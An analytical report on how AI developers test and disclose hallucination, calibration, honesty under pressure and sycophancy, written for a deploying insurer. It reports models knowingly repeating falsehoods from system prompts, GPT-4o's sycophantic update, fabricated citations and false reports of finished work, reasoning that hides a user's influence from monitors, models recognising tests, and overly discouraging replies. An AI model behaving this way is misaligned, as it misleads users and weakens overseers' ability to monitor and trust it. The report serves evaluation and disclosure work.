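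This disclosure was unusually informative. OpenAI showed customers that the confidence of the second model, which they were buying, deserved less trust than that of the version it hadn't released. The plots also suggested that something in the process of making the model helpful had damaged its calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprinted the plots and emphasized this point. They argue that learning to predict text tends to produce calibrated probabilities, and that the damage comes later. The plots are less informative about ordinary use, in which customers don't give the model four options to choose from.

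In the 2024 paper that introduced SimpleQA, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI tested models in a way closer to ordinary use. They asked several models to answer in their own words and state their confidence as a percentage. The models' accuracy was well below their stated confidence, though larger models did better than smaller ones. An insurer that plans to ask a model how sure it is would want a plot of accuracy against stated confidence for the version it is buying.

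The honesty chapter of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card reports neither a calibration curve nor a calibration error. Its four tests cover factual recall, honesty under pressure, lenience towards transcripts that the model believes another Claude wrote, and the undisclosed use of leaked answers in programming tasks. The abstention results can't replace a calibration measure, because they show how often the model declined to answer but count every attempted answer the same, whether the model was barely sure or certain. Jackson and colleagues describe AA-Omniscience as a test of "knowledge calibration", but only in the looser sense of whether a model answers or abstains, since none of the three published scores uses a stated confidence.

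Publishing a calibration figure would take little extra work. Anthropic already reports results for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. "Humanity's Last Exam" reports each model's calibration error next to its accuracy, based on the confidence the model states with each answer.

In the card for Fable and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because it overestimated how new minor variations on existing work were. This conclusion, quoted by Mowshowitz, comes from an exercise in which teams with scientific expertise worked with the model on difficult projects. The experts' judgment is a useful warning for a research department, but an insurer can't learn from it how often an answer given with 90 percent confidence is right. Anthropic and others also describe overconfidence during long tasks, mostly through examples.

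### False premises and pressure

The tests so far use sound questions, but customers often start from a mistake. One might write, "Since my policy covers wear and tear, how do I claim for my old carpet?" when the policy excludes wear and tear. A model that explains the claims procedure has accepted the false premise, and the customer will be more convinced of it than before. Testers can check for this by writing questions that assume something untrue or refer to something that doesn't exist, then counting how often the model points out the problem.

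Anthropic included such a test in its April 2026 card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of that part of the card, reports that Mythos Preview rejected the false premise 80.0 percent of the time, compared with 76.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7 percent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The questions were deliberately hard, so the models may well fail less often on customers' everyday misunderstandings.

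Haiku failed to catch 43.3 percent of the false premises on this test, about twice the rate of the other two models (20.0 and 24.0 percent). This difference is the most practical part of the result because a deployer may choose a small model for simple customer questions. Small models are cheaper, and the answers are already in the policy.

However, deployers can't track this figure over time. Anthropic made the test harder for the April card, so the result can't be compared with those in earlier cards, and the honesty chapter for Fable 5.1 has no false-premise test. Customers who want to know whether Fable 5.1 has improved on 80.0 percent will have to test it with their own false-premise questions.

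A model can also make a false statement about something it answers correctly when it isn't under pressure. Knowledge tests do not detect this. MASK, which Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and elsewhere introduced in 2025, tests for it in three steps. The tester first asks a neutral question, such as whether astronauts have landed on the moon, and records the answer as the model's belief. The tester then raises the subject again in a setting that gives the model a reason to say something else, such as instructions to promote a conspiracy theory. Finally, a grader checks whether the second statement contradicts the first.

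The test compares a model's statements with its own beliefs rather than with the facts, so a model that believes a falsehood and sticks to it counts as honest. It is designed this way so that a model can't appear more honest merely by knowing more. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate on their questions but not more honest.

According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Mythos Preview had an honesty rate of 95.4 percent on MASK, compared with 90.3 percent for Opus 4.6 and 89.1 percent for Sonnet 4.6. Mythos 5.1 did worse than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Anthropic used 904 prompts and traced the decline to one source, the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a deployer writes. When the system prompt steered it that way, Mythos 5.1 was more willing to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. The model recognised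 in its reasoning that the claim was false but went along with it, partly because it considered the reply "low-harm".

This explanation is more useful to a deployer than the score. An insurer, for example, writes its own system prompt and can leave out anything untrue. But if its marketing department adds a false line saying that the company settles every claim within a week, Mythos 5.1 may repeat it to customers more readily than earlier models did. Anthropic's explanation does not suggest that customers can now push the model into falsehoods more easily.

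Anthropic described the result as a regression and summarised it as Mythos 5.1 being "less honest under pressure". Some of this is arguably not a failure, since a deployer might want a game character who believes in ancient aliens, and a model that refused to play it would be tiresome. But the model itself sorts harmless falsehoods from harmful ones, and it may class one involving a week's wait for a claim payment as harmless.

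### Search and hedged answers

Developers can fairly object that closed-book tests leave out what their products do to avoid errors. Many products let the model search the web or read the customer's documents, and a model that can look up the Marine Insurance Act doesn't need to remember its date. For such products, the closed-book error rate is a poor guide to how often they make errors in use.

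Kalai and colleagues partly answered this. Search helps when it finds something. When it doesn't, the model must still guess or abstain, and a test that gives no credit for abstaining still favours guessing. A model's record on closed-book questions may therefore hint at what it will do when a policy doesn't cover some point. It is only a hint, because a model might guess freely about history and still keep strictly to a document it has been given, as the two results for Mythos 5.1 suggest.

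Some tests do use documents and have known answers. In the current version of a legal benchmark built with the company Harvey, Artificial Analysis checks each piece of work against the source documents and gives no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. In another benchmark on its list, from the company Wisedocs, models piece together long, scattered medical records, as claims professionals do when they review insurance cases. Both are closer to the insurer's problem than a question about 1906. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 includes results for Harvey's benchmark, but in the chapter on capabilities, where a reader looking for hallucination results might miss them. Anthropic's April card also reports a test of whether models invented content when an input was missing, as the policy would be if the insurer's software failed to attach it.

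A second objection is that closed-book graders commonly treat wrong answers alike whether or not the model hedged. Under the instructions for SimpleQA's grader, for example, a wrong answer is incorrect even if the model said it was unsure. Because a reply such as "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1909" warns the user that it may be wrong, the resulting error rate overstates how often a model misleads an attentive reader.

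Counting hedged errors as abstentions would create a worse problem, because a model could then add "I'm not sure" to every answer, keep the credit for the correct ones and avoid the penalty for the rest. It is better to ask the model to state its confidence as a number and compare those numbers with how often it is right, as a calibration plot does. The numbers would also help the insurer, because its customers may not notice an "I think" in the middle of a paragraph, but its software can act on a confidence score of 60.

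## Error rates measured on real user conversations

Closed-book questions have short, undisputed answers, but real users ask for holiday plans, tax advice or an explanation of their blood tests. A single reply to such a request may contain a dozen statements. A developer can measure these errors because it has its users' conversations, and OpenAI has published results from two tests of this kind. In the GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 cards, it reported how often models made errors on typical ChatGPT prompts. In more recent cards, it reports how models perform on conversations in which a user complained of an error.

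### False claims and faulty replies

The first test appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI gave GPT-5 and its predecessors web access and prompts representative of *production traffic*, the conversations real users have with a deployed model. A grader model, also with web access, picked out the factual claims in each reply and checked them for major and minor errors.

OpenAI reported two error rates. The *claim-level* rate is the share of claims that are false, and the *response-level* rate is the share of replies with at least one false claim. If ten replies contain eight claims each and two of the 80 claims are false, the claim-level rate is 2.5 percent. The response-level rate is 10 percent if both false claims are in the same reply and 20 percent if they are in different replies.

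An insurer should care more about the response-level rate, since a customer usually acts on a reply as a whole. But a model can lower that rate just by making fewer claims, and it can lower the claim-level rate by adding safe statements. It is therefore useful that OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, the chart that accompanies the card, includes the number of correct claims per reply.

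| Model | False claims | Replies with a major error | Correct claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5, fast model | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The fast model replaced GPT-4o, and GPT-5 Thinking replaced o3. Including false claims, the fast model's replies contained about 6.5 claims each and GPT-4o's about 7.8, so part of the drop in faulty replies probably comes from shorter answers. GPT-5 Thinking's replies also contained slightly fewer claims than o3's, but the difference is far too small to explain the fall in faulty replies from 22.0 to 4.8 percent.

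OpenAI shows these levels only in the chart. In the text, it gives relative changes, such as 78 percent fewer replies with a major error for GPT-5 Thinking than for o3. A fall from 2 percent to 0.44 percent would also be a 78 percent reduction.

The claim-level rate includes minor errors, but the response-level rate counts only major ones. GPT-5 Thinking made about 34 errors per 100 replies (7.5 claims per reply, 4.5 percent of them false), yet fewer than five of those replies had a major error. Most of its errors must have been minor, unless the major ones were concentrated in those few replies. The insurer would want to know whether the grader would count an excess misstated by £50 as major or minor.

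OpenAI checked the grader by having people judge the same claims independently, and they agreed with it 75 percent of the time. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to spot real errors that the people had missed. Even so, 75 percent agreement is low when false claims are rare. If a grader marks 5 percent of claims as false, someone who marked every claim true would agree with it 95 percent of the time. The checked sample may have contained unusually many doubtful claims, which would lower the agreement. Either way, the rates are more useful for comparing models marked by the same grader than for estimating the true number of errors.

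### The arithmetic of GPT-5.2's two rates

OpenAI used the same kind of test in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2. It wrote only that GPT-5.2 Thinking performed on par with or slightly better than its predecessors, and showed the overall rates in charts. Aigazine, a news site, reported that 0.8 percent of the model's claims were false and 5.8 percent of its replies contained a major error.

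The two figures seem far apart, but long replies offer many chances to go wrong. If each claim is false with probability *p*, independently of the others, a reply with *n* claims contains at least one false claim with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.008, this reaches 0.058 when *n* is about 7.4. About seven claims per reply would therefore explain the gap between the two figures, close to the 7.5 that GPT-5 Thinking made in the earlier test.

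These rates do not show that errors are independent. Seven is about the smallest average number of claims per reply that could produce them. If 58 of 1,000 replies contain a major error, there must be at least 58 false claims, which at a rate of 0.8 percent requires 7,250 claims. The average must be higher if errors cluster. If each faulty reply contained three false claims, there would be 174 of them, and the average reply would need about 22 claims. Minor errors also raise the average, because they count towards the rate of false claims but not the rate of replies with a major error. The replies in this test therefore probably averaged well over seven claims.

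For replies of a fixed length, the response-level rate is lower when false claims cluster in the same replies. A thousand replies of 7.4 claims each would contain about 60 false claims. These would affect nearly 60 replies if they were spread out, but only 20 if they came in groups of three. Fewer of the insurer's customers would be misled, though each would receive more false claims, and staff who found one error in a reply would have good reason to check the rest of it.

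### Why the December figures do not continue the August ones

Aigazine also gave results for the two preceding models. GPT-5.1 Thinking made false claims at a rate of 1.5 percent, and 8.8 percent of its replies had a major error. For GPT-5 Thinking, the figures were 1.1 and 7.3 percent.

Four months earlier, OpenAI had reported 4.5 and 4.8 percent for GPT-5 Thinking. Its claim-level rate had apparently fallen by three quarters while its response-level rate had risen by half. A change in the model's accuracy alone is unlikely to explain both. OpenAI may have used different prompts or a different grader, or the grader may have divided replies into more, smaller claims. The model may also have changed, since OpenAI says in both cards that it tests the latest versions of older models, whose results can differ slightly from those at launch.

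In the December test, which put both models through the same procedure, GPT-5.2 Thinking produced about a fifth fewer faulty replies than GPT-5 Thinking. A deployer who compared GPT-5.2 Thinking's December rate (5.8 percent) with GPT-5 Thinking's rate in the August card (4.8 percent) would conclude that the newer model produced more. Rates from different cards shouldn't be plotted on the same graph, even when the test has the same description.

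How large the improvement sounds also depends on who describes it. According to AINews, OpenAI's launch announcement said that GPT-5.2 Thinking gave replies with errors 30 percent less often than GPT-5.1 Thinking. That roughly matches the fall from 8.8 to 5.8 percent, whereas "on par with (or slightly better)" suggests a smaller improvement. The absolute difference is three replies in a hundred, which is probably the most useful figure for someone deciding whether to switch.

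Web access affects error rates at least as much as the choice of model version. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) cites Mashable's figures of 10.9 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 12.7 percent for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 16.8 percent for GPT-5 Thinking, and adds that GPT-5.2's rate was lower with browsing. These are probably response-level rates without browsing. If so, browsing roughly halved GPT-5.2's rate, and GPT-5.1 had a lower rate than GPT-5 without browsing but a higher one with it. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5 card that many queries through its API, which businesses use to connect their own software to a model, don't use browsing. The higher figures are therefore a better starting point for an insurer buying access that way.

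The December card's only result by subject is that GPT-5.2 Thinking, with browsing, had a hallucination rate below 1 percent in each of five areas, including "legal and regulatory" and "financial and tax". In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI used "hallucination rate" to mean the share of claims that contain errors. If the term means the same here, almost one in ten replies with ten claims could still contain an error.

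### Replaying the conversations that users flagged

In 2026 OpenAI changed the test to use ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI removes identifying details, has the new model reply, and reports whether the new reply contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. For example, if a user flagged an answer that dated the Marine Insurance Act to 1909, a new model that gives the right year but names the wrong monarch has made an error without repeating the flagged one.

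Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a collection of sourced claims, records OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3 percent fewer inaccurate claims on flagged conversations, and 52.5 percent fewer than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance. The reported improvement therefore differed by about 15 percentage points between the two sets of prompts. Neither figure comes with a starting error rate, so the reductions don't show how many errors remain. A fall from 80 to 50 percent and a fall from 8 to 5 percent are both reductions of 37.5 percent.

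In its July 2026 card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged errors significantly less often. Larger models in the family tended to do better than smaller ones. In its September card, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra made "substantially fewer" errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat flagged ones. The gains were clearest at the fastest settings, where the model reasons least before it answers. Both cards show the error rates only in a chart, not in the text.

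The gains at fast settings matter commercially because most people use the models that way. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it runs safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings to reflect "the vast majority of usage". An insurer that wants instant replies on its website should look for results at those settings, while one whose customers can wait may gain less from moving to Astra.

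OpenAI kept the flagged-conversation test in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update dated October 7, and in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which followed on October 26 and covers GPT-6.1 Terra. In *Introducing GPT‑6 Sol and Luna*, the company promises to bring Astra's advances in factuality to "faster, more affordable models". Buyers of the cheaper models still need separate results for them, because the GPT-5.6 card had already shown that smaller models in the same family tend to make more mistakes.

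OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated November 17, was the company's fourth system card in under eleven weeks. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. Comparisons between models are therefore safest within the newest card.

### What happens when old failures become the test

OpenAI says it chose the conversations behind the new figures to capture cases especially prone to hallucination, and it expects error rates on them to be "much higher" than in production.

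The choice of conversations can also bias the comparison between models. Suppose an old and a new model each answer 50 of 1,000 everyday questions wrongly, including 20 that both get wrong. Each has an error rate of 5 percent. Users flag the old model's 50 errors, and the developer tests both models on those 50 questions. If each model answers as it did before, the old one gets all 50 wrong and the new one gets 20 wrong. The new model appears to make 60 percent fewer errors because the test leaves out the 30 questions that only it gets wrong.

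How much this affects OpenAI's results depends on which models the conversations came from. OpenAI says only that they came from users of "our prior models." If many came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison with Astra puts Sol at a disadvantage, though a smaller one than in the example, because models don't give the same answer every time. If they came from models older than both, the comparison is fairer.

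Users also flag only the errors they notice. Someone who already knows the date of the Marine Insurance Act will catch a wrong one, but a customer who asks whether her policy covers burst pipes doesn't know the answer, and she will probably believe a wrong "yes" until the insurer rejects her claim. The flagged conversations are likely to underrepresent errors of this kind.

OpenAI's figures on deception in the GPT-5.2 card allow a rough check on how the selection of prompts affects measured error rates. In the card, a reply is deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, for example by making up citations or sounding more confident than the reasoning behind it. OpenAI measured deception in real traffic from tests before release, using automated monitors that read the model's reasoning, and also on prompts resembling those that had led to deception in the past.

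| Model | Real traffic | Prompts chosen for past deception |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 7.7% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.6% | 5.4% |

As expected, rates were higher on the chosen prompts than in real traffic, but they were about one and a half times as high for GPT-5.1 and more than three times as high for GPT-5.2, so no fixed factor converts one kind of result into the other. The chosen prompts also made the newer model's improvement look smaller. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the rate fell by 54 percent on those prompts and by 79 percent in real traffic. Choosing prompts can understate an improvement as well as exaggerate it, and a deployer can't correct for this without knowing how the developer chose them.

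Averages over everyday traffic can hide failures on rare requests. Deception in real traffic fell with GPT-5.2 Thinking, but the model did much worse when OpenAI removed the image from a question about an image and demanded a strict format, such as a single whole number. It answered anyway 88.8 percent of the time, up from 34.3 percent for GPT-5.1 Thinking. OpenAI attributed this to the model putting the format ahead of admitting that it couldn't answer. Such requests are too rare in ChatGPT to move the average, but an insurer's software might send thousands a day if it asks for a bare "yes" or "no" and sometimes fails to attach the policy.

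### What the change of test cost deployers

Flagged conversations have advantages for a developer. At a response-level error rate of 5.8 percent, a tester has to grade about 1,700 replies to find 100 faulty ones. If the model makes errors in 40 percent of flagged conversations, 250 are enough, and small differences between two good models become easier to see. OpenAI gave a similar reason for making its safety tests harder, since its models had come close to perfect scores on the older ones. The second metric also shows whether a company's next model still makes a particular kind of mistake that has caused problems before.

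Deployers lost an estimate of how often replies contain major errors in ordinary use. Using the old rate of 5.8 percent as a rough guide, an insurer that expects 10,000 replies a month could plan for about 580 with a major error and decide how many staff it needs to check them. The estimate would be rough because people also use ChatGPT for recipes and homework, and a grader that checks claims on the web may be unable to verify what one customer's policy covers. A rate measured on flagged conversations doesn't support even a rough estimate. It also counts any error, while the old response-level rate counted only major ones, so a deployer can't use it to extend the earlier series.

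OpenAI still estimates everyday rates for some other failures. It measured sycophancy in real traffic for the GPT-5 card and used a method it calls deployment simulation for the GPT-5.6 card. In this method, OpenAI takes real conversations with the old model, has the new model write the next reply, and uses an automated judge to look for misconduct in the reasoning. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 this way, the typical estimate differed from the model's real rate by a factor of 1.5. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that occurs once in a thousand replies from one that occurs once in a hundred.

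For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted 10 percent fewer cases of concealed uncertainty and about 30 percent fewer false reports of finished work. Some other failures became more common, but OpenAI did not consider these increases especially risky, noting that fabricated facts were very rare and that its judge was less precise in spotting them. Fabrication apparently increased too, then, although Sol made slightly fewer errors than its predecessor on flagged conversations. Both results can be right, because a model can make an honest mistake without any sign in its reasoning that it invented something. OpenAI also used a lenient threshold for statistical significance and did not correct for testing many categories at once, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

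OpenAI could still run its original test alongside the new one. Until it does, a deployer can use both methods itself. The insurer can keep every conversation in which a customer or an employee reports a false statement and rerun them on any new model it considers. It can also have staff check a random sample of replies against the policies, so that it doesn't rely only on errors that somebody noticed. If they check 300 replies and find no false statements, the insurer can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one reply in a hundred contains one.

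## How sycophancy is tested and reported

Users can flag factual errors, but those who enjoy a flattering reply have little reason to complain and may even give it a thumbs-up. Developers therefore have to look for sycophancy themselves. OpenAI did not do this before it released an update to ChatGPT in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company saw from early usage that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users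 at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI provisionally traced the problem to how it had trained the update. During this training, the model writes replies, several reward signals rate them, and highly rated replies become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. OpenAI believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

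Before releasing the finished update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some employees who tried the model by hand said that it "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had research under way on related problems, but none of the tests it required before a release was designed to measure sycophancy. The company put the users' approval ahead of the employees' unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

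OpenAI wrote that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. A more basic problem is that the tests measured whether users liked the model. Users may like sycophancy, so a more sycophantic model could have scored better. Testing more users would not have corrected this and would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The episode also exposed a gap in disclosure. OpenAI describes its safety tests in system cards for "big new launches", but it expected this update to be subtle and did not announce it proactively. No system card published by that weekend mentioned the change, and OpenAI later admitted that its release notes had said too little about it. OpenAI promised to explain known limitations when it announces smaller updates too. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems such as hallucination,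 deception and personality block a launch, even when it can't measure them perfectly.

### What the GPT-5 figures measure

OpenAI published its first results after these promises in the GPT-5 card of August 2025. It compared the new models with the most recent version of GPT-4o in two ways.

| Test | Model | Result (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed messages | GPT-4o | 0.145 |
| Fixed messages | GPT-5, fast model | 0.052 |
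| Fixed messages | GPT-5 Thinking | 0.040 |
| Real traffic, free users | GPT-5, fast model | 69% less sycophancy than GPT-4o |
| Real traffic, paid users | GPT-5, fast model | 75% less sycophancy than GPT-4o |

For the offline test, OpenAI used a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could provoke a bad reply. For the online test, it estimated how common sycophancy was from a random sample of replies in early A/B tests. This improved on April's A/B test because OpenAI now examined the replies themselves instead of relying on whether users liked them.

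The two tests agree fairly well. The fast model's offline score was 64 percent lower than GPT-4o's, not far from the declines of 69 and 75 percent in real traffic. The improvement was therefore probably not peculiar to the messages OpenAI had chosen. (A reader should take the offline scores from the table in the card. The sentence that introduces them gives the two numbers in the wrong order, so that 0.145 appears to belong to GPT-5.)

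OpenAI says only that its scoring reflects "the level of sycophancy", which leaves the meaning of GPT-4o's 0.145 unclear. The score could mean that about one reply in seven was thoroughly sycophantic and the others were fine, or that nearly every reply was slightly too agreeable. If an insurer's model occasionally promises cover that doesn't exist because a customer insisted, staff need to find those replies. If the model is merely too warm in every reply, the insurer may decide to accept that.

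The real-traffic figures are easier to interpret, but OpenAI reported only the declines, without a starting rate. It called the measurement preliminary and did not explain why the decline was larger for paid users.

OpenAI also scored GPT-5's replies for sycophancy during training and used the scores as a reward signal. The replies came from conversations representative of real traffic. This is a sensible way to reduce sycophancy, but it makes later scores harder to interpret. If the same scorer or a similar one graded the tests, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid the kinds of sycophancy that the scorer detects. OpenAI did not say whether the tests used a different scorer. The agreement between the two tests provides little reassurance, since both could have missed the same kinds of sycophancy.

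*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the card, develops this worry by comparing models with people. People dislike obvious flattery, so a flatterer learns to hide it, and hidden flattery is more dangerous. The commentary still considers subtler sycophancy a large short-term improvement over GPT-4o's blatant kind, but predicts that training against one visible fault at a time won't work in the long run. The GPT-5 results neither confirm nor refute this. OpenAI would need a test that didn't depend on anyone recognising flattery in a reply. For example, it could give the model the same essay twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare the marks.

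According to OpenAI's card, system prompts, the company's first remedy in April, are easy to change but affect a model's output less than further training does. OpenAI did not present this as advice, but deployers can use it. An insurer, for example, can tell its chatbot not to give way to insistent customers, but it should test whether the instruction works.

### Memory and earlier conversations

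A fixed test message usually comes with no history, but a model someone uses regularly may have information about their job, opinions and recent questions. In its account of the April update, OpenAI wrote that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

Later research suggests the effect is fairly common. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) tested several models with and without two weeks of interaction history from each of 38 people. The study distinguished *agreement sycophancy* (overly affirmative replies) from *perspective sycophancy* (replies that reflect the user's viewpoint).

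Agreement sycophancy tended to increase when the models had context. The largest increases came with memory profiles, which are stored summaries of information about a user, and reached 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models became more agreeable even when the context was synthetic and unrelated to the user. Llama 4 Scout, for example, showed a 15 percent increase. Perspective sycophancy increased only when a model could accurately infer the user's views from the context.

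The sample of 38 people is small, and the models are now old. But personalisation does not easily explain the result for synthetic context, since the model had no real person to adapt to. A long conversation alone may make some models more agreeable.

A model that adapts to each user's preferences has more opportunities to tell each of them what they want to hear. This complicates OpenAI's remark, in its first statement about the withdrawal, that with so many users "a single default can't capture every preference", though the remark is true of tone. Deployers who use memory should therefore repeat any sycophancy test with memory switched on. For example, an insurer could give its chatbot the same disputed claim twice, once from a new customer and once with a profile of someone who has held a policy for twenty years and complains often.

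### What OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra

The GPT-6 Astra card has no section on sycophancy in its chapters on model safety, health, hallucinations and alignment, or in its appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The chapters cover some related behaviour.

*Emotional reliance* is an unhealthy dependence on the model for support. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI said it was still learning to measure this, partly because cases seemed rare. It later added a new set of test conversations in the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which compares the August 15, 2025, version of GPT-5 Instant with an update released on October 3. More than 170 mental health experts contributed to the wider project, and OpenAI reported that replies falling short of its desired behaviour had become 65 to 80 percent less common.

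For Astra, OpenAI tests emotional reliance in long conversations with a simulated user who tries to draw out bad replies. It checks every reply instead of only the last one, and found that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. As with the flagged conversations, OpenAI chose hard cases, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary traffic. They also can't be used as a sycophancy score, because a model could be very careful with a lonely user and still agree with someone who wrongly says that 15 percent of 240 is 32.

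The most relevant evidence is in the chapter on monitorability, meaning how well an automated monitor can detect what a model is doing, for instance by reading its written reasoning. In one test, "Health Queries: Patient Opinion", OpenAI makes a controlled change to a health question and checks whether the monitor can detect that the change influenced the answer. Judging by the test's name, the change adds the patient's own opinion.

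OpenAI found that the added information shifted Astra's answers, but that the model's reasoning gave an "independent-looking rationale" for them. The influence would have been hard to see from the reasoning alone. Astra's final answers mentioned the added information more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

OpenAI did not report how often or how far the answers shifted. According to a technical note, however, it leaves out results from tests of this kind if fewer than 10 percent of the questions show a detectable effect. Since it included this test for both models, the change must have had a detectable effect on at least 10 percent of the questions in most of the settings it tried.

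Some of that influence may be legitimate. A patient who suspects an allergy because her rash began the week she got a cat has given the model useful information. If she says only that she is sure it's an allergy, the answer should hardly change. OpenAI could turn the test into a sycophancy measure by separating these cases and publishing how much the answers change. For now, a deployer learns that a user's opinion can affect Astra's answers and that the model's explanation may not mention it. The insurer therefore shouldn't assume that an insistent customer had no effect on a reply just because the explanation cites only the policy.

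### Anthropic's automated behavioral audit

Anthropic uses an *automated behavioral audit*, in which one model plays users in many simulated conversations and a model scores the replies. The audit resembles OpenAI's test of emotional reliance but covers many more kinds of behaviour.

To audit an insurer's chatbot this way, a tester would first write a short scenario, such as a customer who is certain that her policy covers a worn-out carpet. A model then plays the customer, writing her first message and her responses to the chatbot. She might repeat herself, get upset, or mention a neighbour whose claim succeeded. When the conversation ends, a scoring model rates the transcript for sycophancy and other traits, perhaps on a scale from 1 (none) to 10 (extreme). The tester repeats this with many scenarios, averages the ratings and tests older models on the same scenarios for comparison.

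Unlike a fixed set of messages, a simulated customer can respond to what the chatbot says. A model may keep its answer at first and give in at the customer's fourth attempt to change it, which a test with a single message would miss. The scoring model also doesn't need an answer key, so the audit can cover praise for a bad poem as well as agreement with false arithmetic. However, the tester has to trust the scoring model's judgment about how much praise is too much.

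The audit in Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 begins on page 73. Besides character traits, it covers cooperation with misuse, inappropriate refusals, misleading users and worrying behaviour that the model starts on its own. Unless Anthropic notes otherwise, the results in the card come from the final model with its safeguards in place, as sold to deployers.

In its summary of the alignment results, Anthropic describes Sonnet 5's sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 also did better on most of the other alignment measures, but fell short of Anthropic's more capable Opus and Mythos models. Anthropic markets Sonnet 5 as offering nearly the intelligence of Opus at a lower price. A buyer who chooses Sonnet may get most of Opus's ability but not its behaviour, so it is worth comparing the two models' sycophancy scores before deciding.

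### When a model becomes too discouraging

Anthropic also reported that "wet blanket" replies, which it defines as having an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing tone towards the user, had become slightly more common in Sonnet 5. For example, a customer might tell the insurer's chatbot that she plans to retile her bathroom and ask whether her policy covers accidental damage. A wet-blanket reply would answer her question but add that amateurs usually regret such projects and that she should have thought about insurance sooner.

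A model that never agrees with users, even when they are right, would get a perfect score on a test that measures only sycophancy.

The same problem arises with facts. Suppose 100 customers dispute something a chatbot has told them, and 80 of them are wrong. The insurer compares two models.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Gives way to a customer who is wrong | 16 of 80 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
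| Refuses to correct itself when the customer is right | 2 of 20 (10%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Conversations that end with a wrong answer | 18 | 16 |

Model D is only a quarter as sycophantic as model C, which would look impressive in a system card. But almost as many of its conversations end with a wrong answer, including twelve in which the customer was right and the model didn't change its answer. Model C would be the better choice if more of the customers were right. With 30 right and 70 wrong, and the same percentages, model C would end 17 conversations with a wrong answer and model D between 21 and 22.

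Anthropic therefore helped deployers by mentioning both changes in one sentence of its executive summary. The findings don't show that one change caused the other. Training against sycophancy could plausibly make a model more discouraging, but Sonnet 5 differs from Sonnet 4.6 in many ways, and the increase in discouragement was slight.

OpenAI deals with a similar trade-off in its tests of harmful requests. The Astra card charts how safely each model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is with legitimate ones, so a model can't appear to improve just by refusing more. OpenAI also reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessors to add "unnecessarily judgmental caveats". It warned that GPT-6 Luna's high scores for resisting manipulation might partly reflect a general tendency to refuse requests. A chart of sycophancy against discouraging replies would let deployers check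 whether a model had become less sycophantic just by being more discouraging.

### What simulated conversations can miss

A simulated conversation is informative only if the model behaves as it would with a real user, and models increasingly recognise tests. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 mentioned being in an evaluation significantly more often than earlier models. Tests also appeared largely distinguishable from real use in the model's internal representations (its patterns of activity). Anthropic found that this awareness had only modestly affected behaviour so far, but considered the trend worth watching closely.

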